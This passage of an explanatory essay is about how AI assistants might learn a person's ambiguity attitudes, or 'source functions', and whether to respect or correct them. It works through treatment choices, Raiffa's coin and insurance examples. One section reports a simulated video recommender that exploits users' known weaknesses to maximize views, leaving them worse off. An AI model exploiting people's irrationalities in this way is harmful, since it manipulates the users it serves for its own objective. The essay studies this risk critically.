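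With this freedom, the learner needs a separate g for each source and each probability, and knowing g at 90% doesn't help it predict her choice on a snowy day with a 10% chance of arriving on time. A source function would predict that choice, though the prediction could be wrong if her curve had a different shape. Lang and Forré also prove that a covering model leaves at least as many rewards possible as the true model does, so the learner may need more feedback to settle on one. They suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain most human concepts, but they have not tested this.

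### Keeping several candidate rewards

When several rewards fit the data, a program can keep all of them instead of picking one. Lang and Forré define the set of values that are compatible with a person's feedback. Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm that checks whether a proposed utility function would make the person's observed behavior close to the best available. In both cases, the values that are accepted depend on the assumed model of choice, so a learner with the wrong model can exclude the person's true values.

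Lazzati and Metelli prove that choosing arbitrarily from such a set can lead to poor plans. Two utility functions may both fit everything a person did in one environment, yet share no best plan once the odds change. Observing the person in more environments shrinks the set. In principle, seeing all of her best plans in every possible environment would leave only one utility function, but no real dataset comes close to this.

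Suppose the program that books the student's trip has data only on her choices between a bet on her score for Lisbon and a coin toss for Rome. It has the correct values for Lisbon (100) and σ (10), and it allows the weight of her score to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Each weight implies a different value for Rome, from 92.2 to 132.2.

The program can act cautiously on this range in more than one way. If it maximizes the guaranteed value, it books Lisbon, which is worth 100 in every case, while Rome might be worth only 92.2. If it minimizes how much better the other trip could have been, it books Rome, because Lisbon could be better by at most 7.8, while Rome could be better than Lisbon by 32.2. Given her true values, the second rule leads to the right choice, but the program would have to choose between the rules without that information. If it can reach her before booking, it should ask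 which city she would rather visit.

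## Whether source preference is a bias or a value

A program needs Nadia's beliefs, utilities and source functions to predict what she will choose. Even if it had all three exactly right, it would have to decide which of them to use when it acts for her. It could weight outcomes by her source functions, as she does, or by plain probabilities.

Suppose an assistant has to pick one of two treatments for her. She believes, correctly, that each has an 80% chance of curing her. Doctors have used one for decades, and the other is new. A cure is worth 100 to her, and the new treatment also spares her a hospital stay, which is worth 10 whether or not she is cured. If she feels about the familiar treatment as she does about the temperature in Lyon, and about the new one as she does about the foreign stock index, she gives the familiar treatment's 80% chance a weight of 0.77 and the new one's a weight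 of 0.60.

| How the assistant weights the chances | Value of the familiar treatment | Value of the new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| With her source functions | 77 | 70 |
| With plain probabilities | 80 | 90 |

If the assistant uses her source functions, it picks the familiar treatment, as she would. If it uses plain probabilities, it picks the new one, which has the better average result by her own utilities. More data about her choices would not settle which to use. The assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, here about whether her reluctance is a mistake.

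### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with what Machina and Siniscalchi call the standard argument against such preferences. The argument uses Ellsberg's three-color urn, in which 30 of the 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Raiffa put the two bets most people like, red and "black or yellow", in one package, and the two they like less, black and "red or yellow", in another. In each package, a fair coin decides which bet counts.

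| Ball drawn | Package A: red on heads, "black or yellow" on tails | Package B: black on heads, "red or yellow" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Wins on heads | Wins on tails |
| Black | Wins on tails | Wins on heads |
| Yellow | Wins on tails | Wins on tails |

Both packages have a 50% chance of winning, whatever the color of the ball. Yet someone with the usual preferences prefers each bet in package A to the matching bet in package B, so it seems she should prefer A. Raiffa wrote that "something must give."

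Suppose the prize is $100 and she values the bets on red and on "black or yellow" according to their known odds, at $33.33 and $66.67, but values the ambiguous bets on black and on "red or yellow" at only $25 and $55. If she thinks of the coin as landing first, package A is worth $50 to her, the average of $33.33 and $66.67, and package B is worth $40, the average of $25 and $55. If she thinks of the ball as drawn first, both are worth $50. Her chance of winning is the same in either order, but she values package B $10 less when she thinks of the coin as landing first.

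She can answer that a package doesn't have to be worth the average of its parts. Black and "red or yellow" are opposite events, so if the urn's contents make one bet worse, they make the other better. The coin cancels the ambiguity, so she can consistently value package B at $50 while disliking both bets in it.

This answer leaves her open to losing money, because the protection disappears once the coin lands. She then holds a single ambiguous bet and would pay up to $8.33 or $11.67, depending on which bet it is, to swap it for the matching bet with known odds. If she does, she ends up with package A and is about $10 poorer on average, even though she considered A and B equally good beforehand. She can avoid the loss by deciding in advance not to swap, but then she has to ignore her preference after the coin lands.

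Machina and Siniscalchi also describe a reply by Brewer, who argued in 1963 that Raiffa's comparison applies only if people are free to bet on either an event or its opposite. Nadia cannot do this because no treatment will cure her exactly when the new one fails, so a coin flip cannot cancel her uncertainty about it. A defender of Raiffa could respond that an attitude that leads to inconsistency with urns is still unsound when no coin flip is available to reveal the problem. Both points can be right, because Raiffa's argument shows that the attitude can leave people worse off, but not that it leaves Nadia worse off in this choice, apart from the hospital stay.

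Fellner defended people's right to such preferences but asked whether they would lose them as they got used to the uncertainty. Professional experience does not seem to be enough to remove them. Machina and Siniscalchi cite studies in which actuaries and experienced insurance underwriters also avoided ambiguity, although many of the decisions were hypothetical.

An analyst who accepts expected utility as the standard for good decisions would still estimate source functions, but only to find the utilities and beliefs behind a person's choices. The analyst would then leave the source functions out of the advice. Baillon and colleagues offer their theory both to analysts who want to include ambiguity attitudes in advice and to those who only want to describe behavior.

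### When the evidence is thin

The best case for keeping the attitude starts from decisions in which nobody can say what the probability is. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) imagine a couple, John and Lisa, considering extra insurance against heart disease. Both are 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure. In May 2010, five online calculators from medical organizations put John's ten-year risk at 25%, 25%, 27%, 50% and 53%. Their estimates for Lisa ranged from 11% to 27%.

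Savage's axioms imply that John should act as if he had a single probability, but they don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that if he had good reasons for a particular figure, other people should accept it too. If he has none, it may be more rational to admit that he doesn't know than to base an important decision on an arbitrary number. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, likewise argues that rationality does not require such probabilities.

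Suppose the insurance costs €3,500 and pays €10,000 if John develops heart disease. The five estimates average 36%, which makes the policy worth €3,600, so he should buy it. If he had missed the website with the 50% estimate, the average would have been 32.5% and the policy would have been worth only €3,250, so his decision would depend on how long he spent searching.

But John has to decide whether to buy the insurance, and a rule for acting on a range of probabilities also needs a number. If he uses a weighted average of the highest and lowest estimates, he should buy when the highest gets more than about 36% of the weight. He can't get the weight from the calculators' results, so he has replaced an arbitrary probability with an arbitrary degree of caution. He may still find it easier to say how cautious he wants to be than how likely he is to fall ill.

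Gilboa and Marinacci also warn that Ellsberg's urns make the problem look too easy. People are tempted to give each color a probability of one half because they know exactly as much about one as about the other, but John has no such symmetry to rely on.

Their argument supports Nadia's caution only if she has less evidence about the new treatment. Suppose the familiar treatment cured 8,000 of 10,000 patients and the new one cured 16 of 20. Both cured 80%, but the new treatment's true cure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, compared with 79% to 81% for the familiar one. If both had cured 8,000 of 10,000, missing information would not be a reason to prefer the familiar one. The argument also doesn't support subject 9, who preferred a bet on her own score to a lottery with better and precisely known odds.

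Baillon and colleagues note that many analysts now use ambiguity models to give advice, for instance on climate policy. Policymakers may have reasons for caution that a single patient lacks. If a health service gave the new treatment to 10,000 people, between 5,800 and 9,200 might recover, and the service might think the harm from the bad result would far outweigh the benefit from the good one. Ordinary expected utility can represent that concern without a source function. The use of ambiguity models in policy is therefore weak evidence that an assistant should preserve one person's reluctance to try something unfamiliar.

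An assistant might also keep only part of the attitude. Baillon and colleagues attribute insensitivity partly to how vague a person finds the information and partly to cognitive ability, and they regard the cognitive part as irrelevant to what people should do. Suppose half of Nadia's insensitivity toward the new treatment comes from limited evidence, and the rest, along with all of her slight insensitivity toward the familiar one, comes from difficulty with probabilities. If the assistant corrects only for the difficulty, the familiar treatment is worth 80 and the new one 77.5. It would pick the familiar treatment after all, but by a much smaller margin. The assistant could not learn how to divide her insensitivity from her choices alone.

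### Why a person might prefer one source

Whether Nadia would want an assistant to share her reluctance depends on the reason for it. If she wants to avoid blame, her reluctance should weaken when nobody is watching. *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* cites one study in which people avoided ambiguity more when others could observe their choice, and another in which they avoided it less when nobody, including the experimenter, could see whether they had won.

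Few patients would say they want a worse treatment because its failure would be easier to explain. A doctor who answers to a hospital might have a better reason to care about blame, but the patient doesn't share that reason. If the assistant makes the choice, the blame may also fall on the assistant, and then Nadia no longer needs protection from it.

People may also enjoy using a skill, and most would endorse that as a reason. A keen cook may prefer making dinner to ordering it even if both are equally likely to turn out well. An assistant should leave the cooking to her, but it should not conclude that she wants it to give extra weight to every outcome that depends on cooking, including a bet on somebody else's dinner. To test for enjoyment, a researcher could offer her the same chance of the same result with and without the activity. In the experiments by Klein and colleagues, people chose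 games of skill about as often for somebody else as for themselves, so their own enjoyment probably wasn't the main reason.

Control over one's life is a different reason, because a person can want it without enjoying the activity. Someone might run a struggling shop rather than take a job with the same prospects, so that her future depends on her own decisions. She could know all the odds and still endorse this preference. The preference would also give her a reason to object if an assistant made a decision for her without asking, even if she would have made the same one.

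*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* cites an experiment in which people paid more to bet on their own quiz answer than on another person's, and did so more often than they thought their own answer was more likely to be right. They may have wanted control or enjoyed feeling clever. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by comparing people's bets on answers they had already given, which they could no longer influence, with their bets on answers they had yet to give.

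### Discomfort at unanswered questions

In the attention-based model that Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein set out in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, a question that a person is aware of but can't answer is an *information gap*. Her utility is

expected utility of the prizes + Σ wᵢvᵢ

where wᵢ is how much attention she pays to question i, and vᵢ is how pleasant or unpleasant her current belief about it is. Betting on a question makes it more important and so increases wᵢ, which lowers her utility when vᵢ is negative and raises it when vᵢ is positive.

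The researchers tested this at an arts festival in Pittsburgh, where they gave 193 people $25 each to bet with. One in five received their final balance as a gift card. Some could bet on which of two players from the local baseball team would get more hits over the next four weeks, and others on which would strike out more often. People chose their stakes before a coin toss decided which player they were betting on, so everyone had the same chance of winning. They bet an average of $19.82 on hits and $17.43 on strikeouts. The researchers expected a larger difference among bigger fans but did not find one.

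In a second experiment, 418 Carnegie Mellon alumni ranked bets on coin tosses and on the university's future positions in a national ranking. One pair of bets was on which of two highly ranked computer science programs would do better, and the other was on which of two lower-ranked science departments would do worse. Most people avoided ambiguity in both cases, but 15.5% tolerated it more for computer science and 8.6% tolerated it less. Of the 35 who sought ambiguity in one case and avoided it in the other, 33 sought it for computer science. The researchers told participants that the lower-ranked departments were in danger of leaving the top 50, so the wording may have contributed to the difference.

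Knowledge of the subject doesn't easily explain these results, which suggests that feelings about a source matter in their own right. If Nadia would spend months worrying about the new treatment, the worry is a real harm, and she could reasonably want an assistant to count it. The assistant should then treat the worry as a bad outcome in itself, not as a reason to discount the chance of a cure. She may worry less if she gets the result sooner, and hardly at all if the assistant is handling something she never thinks about, such as which of two equally reliable couriers delivers a parcel.

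Nadia might not endorse discomfort that depends on how someone describes the options. The same paper cites a 1990 study by Ritov and Baron, in which people were more reluctant to vaccinate with a hypothetical vaccine when the description drew attention to missing information about the risk, although the overall risk was the same. An assistant could describe the risk both ways and see whether her choice changes.

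### Mistakes that explanation might remove

Some source preferences may come from difficulty in combining probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi describe an experiment by Halevy that included an urn whose balls were either all red or all black, with equal chances. A bet on red is then a two-stage bet with a known 50% chance of winning. People who treated such bets like simple 50% bets usually didn't avoid ambiguity. People who avoided ambiguity may have had trouble with the calculation, or they may have understood it and disliked facing two uncertain questions instead of one, as the information-gap model predicts.

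An assistant could show Nadia the calculation and ask again. If she changes her mind, the assistant has good reason to use plain probabilities in similar cases. If she doesn't, she may have a reason that the calculation leaves out. Ellsberg described the behavior of people who violated Savage's axioms as "deliberate and orderly", and some of them kept their preferences after thinking about the conflict. But people can also defend mistakes, so the assistant should consider the reasons she gives as well as whether she keeps her preference. It can weigh a reason like "I don't want to depend on a treatment my own doctor has never used", but "the new one is less likely to work" contradicts what she said she believed.

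### Exploiting a known weakness

A program that can correct for someone's source function can also exploit it. Nadia values an 80% chance of €100 at €77 when the source is familiar and €60 when it is unfamiliar. A seller who knew this could charge her up to €17 to swap the unfamiliar bet for the familiar one, without improving her chance of winning. The seller has exploited her if her preference is a mistake, but not if she values familiarity for its own sake, because then she is paying for something she wants.

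Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only what people want has to offer them some of it to get what it wants, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses has to exploit those. They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Each video has five features that users care about, such as the storyline, and five that merely keep them watching, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that a user watches to the end is

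exp(−D² − T²)

where D measures how far the video is from what the user enjoys, and T how far it is from the tricks that work on that user. But the user's benefit, compared with doing something else, depends only on enjoyment, and equals 10 − 100D².

A system that knew both sets of features and chose videos to maximize completions got about 77% of its videos watched to the end, but left users worse off, with an average benefit of about −2.4. A system that chose the video each user would most enjoy got only about 46% of its videos watched to the end, but the average benefit was about +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases and working out values from behavior.

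The most serious objection is that the system's goal caused the harm in this simulation. The systems that began with less knowledge also tried to maximize completed videos, and they behaved more like the fully informed system as they learned from what users watched. Keeping source functions secret would therefore protect Nadia only temporarily from a program that benefits from her mistakes. The simulation also stipulates which features are worthless to users, while the dispute about source preference is over whether source is one of them.

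Learning values directly is still good advice where possible. An assistant that asks which trip Nadia would prefer if both were certain learns something about her values without learning how to exploit her attitude to uncertainty. If the assistant has only her past choices under uncertainty, it needs a model of that attitude to avoid mistaking the attitude for a value. A developer could then restrict which other programs have access to that model.

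### Reasons instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to making preferences the target at all. A preference ranks one option above another without including the reasons for the ranking, and those reasons determine what a person would want in a new situation. If Nadia prefers the familiar treatment because she trusts her doctor, she may switch when her doctor recommends the new one. If she prefers it because she dreads the unknown, she may not switch even then. Two programs could therefore infer the same source function for her current treatment choices and still predict different preferences in a new situation.

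Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a rational agent need not maximize expected utility, which removes one reason for treating plain probabilities as the default. They add that some values may have no common scale. Nadia might be unable to say whether avoiding a hospital stay makes up for relying on thin evidence, and still not consider the two treatments equally good. A learner that must give every option a number would assign her a preference she doesn't have.

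They propose that an assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For Nadia, a good assistant would presumably explain both treatments, tell her how much evidence supports each, and let her decide. It would not need to choose between keeping her source function and removing it.

The difficulty returns when the assistant can't ask Nadia. The assistant should then do what she would want, but someone has to decide whether that means what she would have chosen or what she would choose after correcting her mistakes. Negotiated standards do not avoid this, because people who dislike unfamiliar risks will bring that dislike to the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer, which helps when such decisions exist. The assistant could also ask Nadia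 in advance, while no treatment is at stake, whether it should apply her caution about new treatments if she is ever too ill to answer.
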